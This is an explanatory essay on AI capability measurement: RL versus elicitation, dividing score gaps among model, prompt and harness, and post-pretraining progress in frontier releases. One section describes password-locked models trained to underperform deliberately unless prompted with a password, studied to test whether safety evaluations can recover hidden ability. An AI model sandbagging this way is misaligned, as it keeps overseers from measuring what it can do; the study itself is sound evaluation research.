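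Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills without supervised examples of combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of small arithmetic problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when SFT had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, RL achieved nothing, even though the model could do every part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with chains of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached 40–48%, and RL then raised that to 50–61%, so most of the ability came from the warm-up.

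The clearest evidence that training can create abilities comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which pretrained a model entirely on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then applied RL that rewarded only correct final answers. The RL-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Because the researchers controlled all the pretraining data, the model can't have memorised the strategies it used from text.

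### Every part but not the whole

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Qu suggests measuring, before RL begins, how often the base model produces a complete correct solution and how well it performs each part when told which part to do. A model that already produces complete solutions needs only amplification. A model that has the parts but almost never assembles them is limited by composition, and a model that lacks some of the parts has to acquire them first.

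Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. The test problems needed two to four operations, including both F and G. The table gives each model's pass@1 before and after the same RL training:

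| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly. But none solved any test problem in 64 attempts, and RL did not improve the two Qwen models. A hundred combined examples were enough to produce some complete solutions, and RL then greatly improved all three models.

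Gemma looks like an exception, since it went from 0% to 47.6% without any combined examples. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, yet RL still built on them. An evaluator who made 64 attempts per problem would have concluded that training created the ability, but with 100,000 attempts per problem might well have concluded that training elicited it.

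This could also explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where others failed. Their model may have produced a few correct combinations by chance during RL, while the models in *Select and Improve* may have produced none. Neither experiment settles this, but researchers could check by counting the successes in the first batches of training.

Measuring the parts proved less useful than measuring complete solutions. Qu also trained models on F and 300 combined examples, without teaching G separately. These models still got G wrong almost every time on its own, but they used it correctly inside some complete solutions, and RL raised their scores from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. A tester who looked only at the separate skills would have expected little gain from RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the parts improves a prediction based on complete solutions.

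When complete solutions are too rare, a developer can supply some. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples the base model to find problems at or beyond its limit. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and RL trains the model to solve them more reliably. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The pass@256 gain may come mostly from the teacher's guidance, since distillation is better than RL at increasing the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts, according to *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*.

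### Bringing back a hidden ability with a few examples

Sampling a model thousands of times takes a lot of compute, and it misses an ability if the model strongly tends to answer badly. A tester can instead fine-tune the model on a few good examples. If its score rises sharply, the examples have probably brought out an existing ability, because there are too few of them to have taught it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this method on models in which they had hidden abilities themselves. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs as poor as a 1-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the lost performance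 without the password.

On programming and competition maths, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on examples from one area of maths also restored ability in the others. In a model locked on both maths and programming, examples of one helped to restore the other, even when the two had different passwords.

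The method failed in some conditions, though. Given examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. Safety tests could therefore underestimate a model that is better than any available demonstrator.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL with no examples, only a score for each attempt. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but did poorly in maths when the model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved the problems. RL had too few successes to reward, the same obstacle that stopped Qu's Qwen models. But here the ability was certainly present, so a failed RL run doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

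A password lock may also be easier to undo than a natural failure. Before locking the models, the researchers had usually trained them to do each task well, so the good behaviour was probably still easy to bring out. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked afterwards.

To apply this to a score gap, a tester can fine-tune the weaker model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and plot its score. An early jump followed by a plateau suggests elicitation. A steady climb, as in Thinking Machines' distillation runs, looks more like learning. The examples must not contain the knowledge under test. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about prompts: a prompt can show that a model knows French if it asks the model to act as a professional translator, but not if it includes a French dictionary.

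### How much post-training has to add

The best-known claim that training brings out existing abilities concerns alignment training, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that this training is superficial, meaning that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and alignment only teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one consistent style, and found that fine-tuning on them produced a strong assistant.

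Interconnects accepts much of this but calls the hypothesis wrong. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but these gains don't always extend to harder tasks. Long reasoning before an answer is also more than a style, since base models that learn it through RL score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

The same essay nevertheless makes a strong case for elicitation. Developers used to teach maths with millions of worked solutions, and one project was still seeing improvements at 14 million. RL on a few thousand problems now takes models further, without showing them any solutions. So few problems could hardly teach the mathematics itself, so most of it must come from pretraining. The comparison makes RL look slightly more data-efficient than it is, because a model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from all of them.

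Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the claim into something measurable. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights:

complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches the target score

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed, and every bit counts towards its length. If a very short program is enough, the model must already have contained almost everything it needed. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers tried many methods and reported the shortest program they found.

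The tested base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, the model reached 78.4%. These results fit Morris and colleagues' finding that training 13 numbers can produce much of the gain from RL.

Other results in the same study are less favourable to the superficial view. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K, and reaching that score took a program of about 6 gigabytes. The developers' post-trained version could reach 82.8% with very little extra. Post-training therefore raised SmolLM3's score beyond what any of the tested programs achieved with the base model. The post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which probably explains some of the difference.

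Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer critics of the hypothesis by arguing that it never had to mean a few examples would produce the best possible score. On their definition, a model can need only a few hundred bytes to become good at a task but gigabytes to reach its best performance. This repair is sensible, but it leaves "superficial" without a fixed threshold, and they don't propose one.

For short maths problems, the evidence better supports the view that training brings out existing abilities. Base models solve most of what their RL versions solve, steering can bring out much of the same reasoning without retraining, and tiny changes produce large gains. The evidence that training creates abilities is strongest for tasks that combine many steps. In experiments where researchers controlled the training data, models went from almost never succeeding at such tasks to succeeding regularly.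 Nearly all these experiments, for either view, used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and far less RL than frontier developers use.

Better data would not settle the whole dispute, because program length and pass@k measure different things. Program length doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. The rule "apply G to the result of F" is very short, so learning it would count as superficial. Yet Qu's two Qwen models, which could do both F and G, went through a full course of RL without finding the rule, so by Li and Liu's definition it was out of their reach, though a developer who knew what was missing could teach it to them with a hundred examples.

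## Dividing a score gap among its causes

When several things change between two releases, a tester can separate their overlapping effects only by running combinations that the developer never released.

### One gap worked from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases a new model with a new system prompt, and an outsider runs both models with both prompts on 500 tasks:

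| | Old prompt | New prompt | Gain from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New model | 55 | 62 | 7 |
| Gain from the model | 15 | 10 | |

The announcement compares the scores of 40 and 62, a gap of 22 points. If the tester changes the prompt first, the prompt gets 12 points and the model gets 10. If the tester changes the model first, the model gets 15 and the prompt gets 7. Both divisions add up to 22, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. Averaging over the two orders gives 9.5 points to the prompt and 12.5 to the model.

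The orders disagree because the prompt helps one model more than the other. The size of that difference is the interaction:

interaction = (62 − 55) − (52 − 40) = −5

Without an interaction between the two changes, the new model would have scored 67 with the new prompt. A negative interaction means their benefits partly overlap. For example, the prompt may tell the model to test its work, which the new model already does more often.

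Averaging splits the interaction equally, but a practical question often calls for one particular order. A company using the old model can adopt the new prompt at almost no cost, so it should compare the old model's score with the new prompt (52) to the new model's score with the same prompt (62), and value the new model at 10 points. A company that has already bought the new model but kept its old prompt can expect to gain 7 points by changing the prompt.

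The choice of order can change the headline of a real study. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and the other way round, and scored how closely each image matched the target. The newer model with its own users' prompts scored 0.0164 higher than the older pairing. That gain divides as follows:

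| Order | Model's share | Prompts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.0079 (48%) |
| Prompts first | 0.0144 (88%) | 0.0020 (12%) |
| Average | 0.0114 (70%) | 0.0050 (30%) |

Jahani and colleagues used the first order and reported that about half the gain came from people adapting their prompts. In the second order, the prompts' share is small enough to be due to chance. The interaction is positive. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the older model apparently couldn't use the extra detail.

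### How much of the division is noise

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its makers could have chosen, so every score has a sampling error. For a score p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 tasks, each score in the invented table has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is √(4 × 2.2²), or about 4.4 points, if the errors are independent. Its 95% range runs from about −14 to +4, so the tester can't tell whether the prompt really helps the new model less. The average shares are more reliable, with a standard error of about 2.2 points each. The prompt's share of 9.5 points could plausibly be anything from 5 to 14.

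Running every combination on the same tasks reduces these errors. An unusually hard task lowers all four scores, and much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one score from another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the difference between two models, A and B:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. The error is 3.1 points if each model gets different tasks, which makes r zero, and falls to 2.2 if both get the same tasks and r is 0.5. An r of 0.5 is realistic because Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the error of the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks is usually about the same as the error of a single score.

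If r is 0.5 between every pair of combinations, the error of the interaction falls from 4.4 to 3.1 points, but an interaction of −5 points could still be chance. The tester would need roughly 1,500 tasks, by Miller's method for choosing a sample size, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that large.

Repeating the runs can also help. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Random variation in the models' answers caused about six times as much error as the choice of tasks. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised the difference between the versions from a doubtful 1.7 standard errors to a clear 3.5.

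Even these error estimates may be too small if tasks come in related groups. Miller found that the true error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the simple estimate. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only twelve code repositories, so it may have a milder form of the same problem.

A tester who keeps the results for each task can also see changes that cancel out in the total. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that prompt changes on a 49-question legal test changed the number of correct answers by only one, but changed between 13 and 17 individual results.

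### Adding budget, persistence and fine-tuning

The invented comparison can continue with one row for each further change. Both models get every change, and each row keeps the changes above it:

| Setup for both models | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| New prompt | 52 | 62 | 10 |
| Twice the token budget | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Up to four messages telling the model to continue | 57 | 64 | 7 |
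| Fine-tuning on the new model's solutions to other tasks | 60 | 65 | 5 |

Together, the changes close two-thirds of the 15-point lead. The new model also improves with a larger budget and more persistence, so comparing the old model's final 60 with the new model's launch score of 62 would wrongly suggest that the old model had recovered 91% of the gap. The fall in the lead from 15 points to 5 is too large to be sampling error, but the single steps of 1 or 2 points could be.

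The old model is still 5 points behind after this much effort with these methods, but that doesn't prove the new model has a stronger base. The tester may have missed a better prompt or stopped the fine-tuning too early, and the table leaves out RL altogether. Even after trying all of those, an untried method might close the gap. For the same reason, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommend treating any dangerous ability that a safety test measures as a lower bound.

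The table also adds the changes in just one order. With five changes (the model and four others), there are 120 orders and 32 combinations to run. A change's average contribution over all the orders is called its Shapley value. With two changes, it is the simple average in the first example.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five common parts of an agent's harness: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. On questions that need facts from several documents, tools contributed 0.177 to the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Planning contributed −0.029, so it lowered the score on average. Over ten repeats, the agent scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts.

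These shares may not carry over to another model. In Liu's first run, adding self-review to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. Over ten repeats, the small model's score fell by only 0.040, and the larger model was run only once, on 100 questions, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

### What leaderboards can tell

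Public leaderboards contain many models and harnesses but few of the combinations that a tester needs. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used statistical modelling to divide the variation in agents' ability among the model, the harness and the particular pairing:

| Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 on SWE-bench Verified | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 of these in which models and harnesses overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
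| All 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a model and a harness appear only together, their effects on the score can't be separated. The second row includes only models that ran in at least two harnesses, and harnesses that ran at least two models. This sample is small, and the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%.

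Even if the percentages were reliable, they would not show how to divide the gap between two particular models. The model's share is large partly because the SWE-bench runs span almost three years and cover a wide range of models. Between two models released a month apart, the harness could easily matter more than the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness where GPT-4o scored only 26%, though GPT-4o scored 38–39% in two other harnesses.

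Studies also define the shares differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, counts the interaction as part of the harness's share. Under that definition, the harness's 14% in the second row would become 19%.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points on a maths benchmark and five on a coding benchmark may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert improvements into training compute. They take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score with the improvement, such as a new prompt or some fine-tuning. They then estimate C′, the training compute that would give the same score without the improvement:

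compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is a checker that picks the best of many solutions to a maths problem. Training the checker on human marks for every step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 points. With the ordinary checker, a model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to training the model with 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

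Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The individual figures are rough because the survey relied on one published paper for each method and included no new experiments.

The gain depends on which model gets the improvement. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 3 points in the invented example. The prompt adds 12 points to the old model, which equals four doublings, or a gain of 16. It adds 7 points to the new model, a gain of only about 5. The gain from a technical improvement can also grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, according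 to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

A very high figure can mean that more compute hardly helps on that benchmark. For one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting, the straight-line method gave an implausible gain of 1.2 million on competition maths. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that gains don't multiply, so two methods with gains of 10 each probably don't give 100 together.

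Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates the gain of OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o at about 9 on GPQA-Diamond. Its estimates across several models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the longer thinking it makes possible. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running the newer model both with and without extended thinking, and found that the two contributed roughly equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for about a threefold gain, because successive gains multiply. But the comparison lacks a fourth combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking, so the equal split applies only when the training is added first and the thinking second. The split also assumes that Claude 3.7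 Sonnet is little more than 3.5 with added reasoning training, which outsiders can't confirm.

### Common errors and their signs

Near the top of a benchmark, a useful change has little room to raise the score. In the invented example, the new prompt multiplies the old model's odds of success by about 1.6, from 40:60 to 52:48. The same multiplier would raise a score of 95 only to 97. A tester can recognize this ceiling effect when gains in points shrink as starting scores rise, but gains in odds shrink much less. In the example, multiplying the odds predicts a score of 66.5 for the new model with the new prompt, while adding points predicts 67. A ceiling therefore explains only half a point of the −5 interaction. Rankings near the top may also mean little. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and could not reliably separate the two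 entries in any pair.

If a model was trained on the test questions, its score will usually drop on new questions of similar difficulty. When only the new model was trained on them, both of its scores in the two-by-two table are too high, and the model gets too much credit. Prompts can leak answers too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that worked examples in one of tau-bench's official harnesses overlap with the benchmark's test set. A tester could easily mistake the resulting gain for better prompting.

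Another common error is tuning the weaker model less thoroughly. If this has happened, its score will keep rising with further tuning after the stronger model's score has levelled off. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that better prompts changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks, and that smaller open models gained more than o3-mini. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), automatic tuning moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ahead of two models that had started above it.

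Pass marks can make a small improvement look sudden. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's success rate on every task from 6% to 9%, and a new model then raises it to 11%. Under this rule, the model passes no tasks with either prompt, and the new model passes all of them. Plotting the success rates removes the jump and shows that the prompt contributed three of the five percentage points.

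## How much of frontier progress comes after pretraining

Frontier companies rarely release their base models, so outsiders can't steer them, retrain them or sample them thousands of times. The next best evidence comes from successive releases that share a base model. If the newer release scores higher, the improvement can't come from the original pretraining.

### Successive models on one base

The best-documented case is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, added a short round of SFT, and then ran RL on coding tasks in its own product's harness. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to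 Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The scores below come from the technical report and Cursor's *Composer* product page.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | | 61.3 | |
| CursorBench 3.1 | | | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

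Composer 2's gain over Kimi ranges from less than one point to 25, depending on the benchmark and the harness. The gain is largest on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness that runs the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points when Kimi also runs in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points over the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. Composer 2.5 scores 6 to 11 points higher than Composer 2, which is a fairer comparison because one company trained both models for the same product.

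An upgrade can take a lot of compute even when the base model stays the same. Cursor spent 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute on its own additional training and RL, nearly six times as much as went into the Kimi base model. Some of that additional training was continued pretraining, so the whole gain can't be attributed to RL. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave a Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same SFT and the same RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL.

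Cursor's RL run also bears on the dispute about elicitation. Both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose throughout training, and Cursor concludes that RL did more than increase the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce. That may be right, but as with Bansal and colleagues' results, more attempts might have shown that the base model could already produce the apparently new solutions too.

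The Grok models are a less certain case. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and Grok 4.6 five weeks later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places Grok 4.6 in the company's "1.5T-scale model family" and says that it extends Grok 4.5, which suggests but doesn't quite confirm that they share a base. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 had, with more reasoning and engineering data, followed by new SFT and RL. Supplemental training seems to be mid-training, so the difference between the two models again reflects more than post-training.

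With both models at high effort, Grok 4.6 scored 65.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long coding tasks, up from 54.0%, and 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 15.7%. On CursorBench 3.2 it gained only 3 points. SpaceXAI says the model stays with complex tasks across many steps and checks its own work more, so persistence may explain part of the gains. But on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take hours and millions of tokens, the score rose only from 29.4% to 31.9%. We'd expect a larger gain there if persistence were the main cause.

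### OpenAI's long run on GPT-4o

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) claims that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. Kourabi and Patel work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and they don't explain how they know this.

If they are right, the gain was very large. OpenAI reports a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and Cursor quotes 74.9% for GPT-5. The harness may have improved between the two tests, and contamination of the benchmark could have raised the later score, so the 42-point difference probably overstates the gain from training. The difference also includes the effect of GPT-5 thinking longer at the time of use.

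Outside observers have tried to check which models share a pretraining run by asking them about people's deaths and plotting accuracy against the month of death. Models from the same run should do badly on similar months. The curves for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 look related, which supports Kourabi and Patel. GPT-5.2's curve looks different. Its knowledge cutoff was also eleven months later than GPT-5.1's and its price was 40% higher, so some observers think it had a new base. Others think the first new base was GPT-5.5. The test can't show conclusively which models share a base, because mid-training on recent text can also change a model's knowledge of recent events.

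### Releases with a new base

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that he thought of GPT-5.5, then codenamed Spud, "as a new base, as a new pre-train", in a quotation collected in *GPT 6*. Some listeners found "I think of" odd and wondered whether he meant something looser, such as RL on the scale of pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name to years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment together, so it doesn't show how much each one added.

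SpaceXAI's partner is more definite. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* says the two companies trained Grok 4.7 on a new base, larger than Grok 4.6's, with a longer RL run weighted towards problems that take many hours. Elon Musk gave its size as 2.1 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. The launch table mostly compares Grok 4.7 at extra high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort, but SpaceXAI's earlier results allow two fairer comparisons:

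| Test and effort setting | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1, high | 54.0% | 65.2–65.9% | 71.0% |
| EEBench (circuit design), high | 50.9% | 53.0% | |
| EEBench, extra high | | 60.0% | 64.0% |

The launch table shows an 11-point gain on EEBench, from 53.0% to 64.0%, but seven of those points come from running the newer model at a higher effort setting. On DeepSWE, the new base and longer RL together added 5 or 6 points, while Grok 4.6 had gained about twice as much over 4.5, apparently without a new base. On EEBench, the new base and longer RL added more than Grok 4.6 had gained, so the two tests together don't show that either kind of training adds more.

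OpenAI's own figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 show a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 62.2%, and GPT-5.4, which many observers think shares its base, scored 75.1%, a gain of 12.9 points. GPT-5.5, which has a new base, reached 82.7%, a smaller gain of 7.6 points. However, when Cursor ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in its own harness, the gap between them was only 6 points, partly because safety filters blocked GPT-5.4 on five tasks, which Cursor scored as zero.

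A new base model may also show only modest gains at launch because some of its RL comes later. Some observers think OpenAI gives each new base only enough RL to beat the previous model, then adds more in later releases, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. If so, the launch score understates what the new pretraining made possible, and the gains in the next few releases look like the result of RL alone, even though the RL worked well partly because the base was better.

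Anthropic's recent releases show that identical weights can produce different scores. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Where its safety classifiers trigger, it scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. On those tasks, a comparison with Opus 4.8 would show almost no progress for Fable 5 but a good deal for Mythos 5.

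This identifies pairs of products, not their base models. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly whether Fable 5.2 has a new base model, and Google doesn't seem to have said whether Gemini 4 does. For Google, the best evidence is an outside estimate about earlier models. Kourabi and Patel believe the company gained especially from larger pretraining, and that it spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining it. Composer 2.5 is close to the opposite extreme, so an average share for "frontier progress" would describe neither case well.

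### Better training or longer thinking

Even when two models share a base, a higher score after RL can come from better answers at the same length or from much longer answers. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to separate these two effects. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that its RL started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version had already been through post-training, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense.

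First, plot the reasoning model's score at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic scale. The points fall close to a straight line. Next, add the older model to the plot and measure how far it falls below that line. This vertical distance is the "RL boost", the gain at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer answers:

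total gain = RL boost + gain from more tokens

| Benchmark | RL boost | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's roughly equal split relied on running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched off, but the model still wrote about twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord's method does not count the benefit of that extra length as a gain from training.

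The straight line is an approximation, since scores can't exceed 100%, and it has to be extended past the shortest answers to reach the older model's token count. Ord notes that a curve would give a somewhat larger RL boost on the AIME questions, though RL would still account for the smaller part of the gain.

A bigger difficulty is that the split again depends on the order of the two changes. Ord adds the RL first and the tokens second. Like Epoch AI, he had no results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much longer answers, and the model may not have been able to make use of the extra length. If the extra tokens alone would have added nothing, adding them first credits RL with all 34 points on MATH level 5. Averaging the two orders then gives RL 20 points and the tokens 14. If the older model could have gained 10 points from longer answers, the average would be 15 for RL and 19 for the tokens.

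Ord is aware of this. He describes RL as teaching the model to use long chains of reasoning productively, and his main concern is who pays. A company pays for training once, but someone pays for an answer 30 times longer every time a user asks a question. His order is right for that purpose, but it doesn't show that a user could have got 28 points by giving the older model a larger budget.

### Whether pretraining stalled

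Ord argued from the premise that the growth of pretraining had stalled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people drew this conclusion from the disappointing release of GPT-4.5, a very large model, by OpenAI in February 2025. The article argues that the race to scale pretraining isn't over.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, argues that the disappointment with GPT-4.5 was predictable. GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, but GPT-4.5 took closer to 10 times as much as GPT-4. A smaller increase should bring a smaller improvement, so the result gave little reason to think returns to compute had fallen. He expects the data centres needed for another hundredfold increase to arrive between 2028 and 2030. Others who accept this argument expect the recent surge in RL to be a one-time boost, after which progress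 will depend on pretraining again.

Ord replied that they disagree less than it seems. He accepts that the scaling laws, which relate compute to how well a model predicts text, may still hold. But he claims that pretraining compute for frontier models now grows less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and that each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit than it used to. He estimates that pretraining contributes roughly half as much to progress as it did before GPT-4.

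The 2026 releases support Nesov on one point, because SpaceXAI has paid for a larger base model and OpenAI says it has a new one. They don't show how much another tenfold increase would help, because they changed the base model and the post-training at the same time. To measure that gain, a company would have to give a smaller and a larger base model the same post-training.

### Better data or a better recipe

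A new base model can also be better without being bigger. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, tested how much of the improvement from 2019 to 2025 came from training text and how much from model design. The researchers took an open model recipe and a public dataset for each year. The first pair was GPT-2 and a collection of web pages linked on Reddit, and the last was OLMo-2 and a heavily filtered scrape of the web. They then trained small models from scratch using combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

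At the largest budget the researchers used, 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe had a gain of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 shouldn't be multiplied. Their product is 44, but the two changes measured together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. The two improvements seem to overlap a good deal in terms of compute, or the estimates are noisy enough to disagree by a factor of three.

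The researchers are cautious about applying this to frontier models. Filtering out bad text probably helps small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to spare. Many design changes mattered because they made huge training runs possible, and experiments with tiny runs can't detect that benefit. The study also left out synthetic data, and its benchmarks favoured ordinary English. That is probably why the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 web pages.

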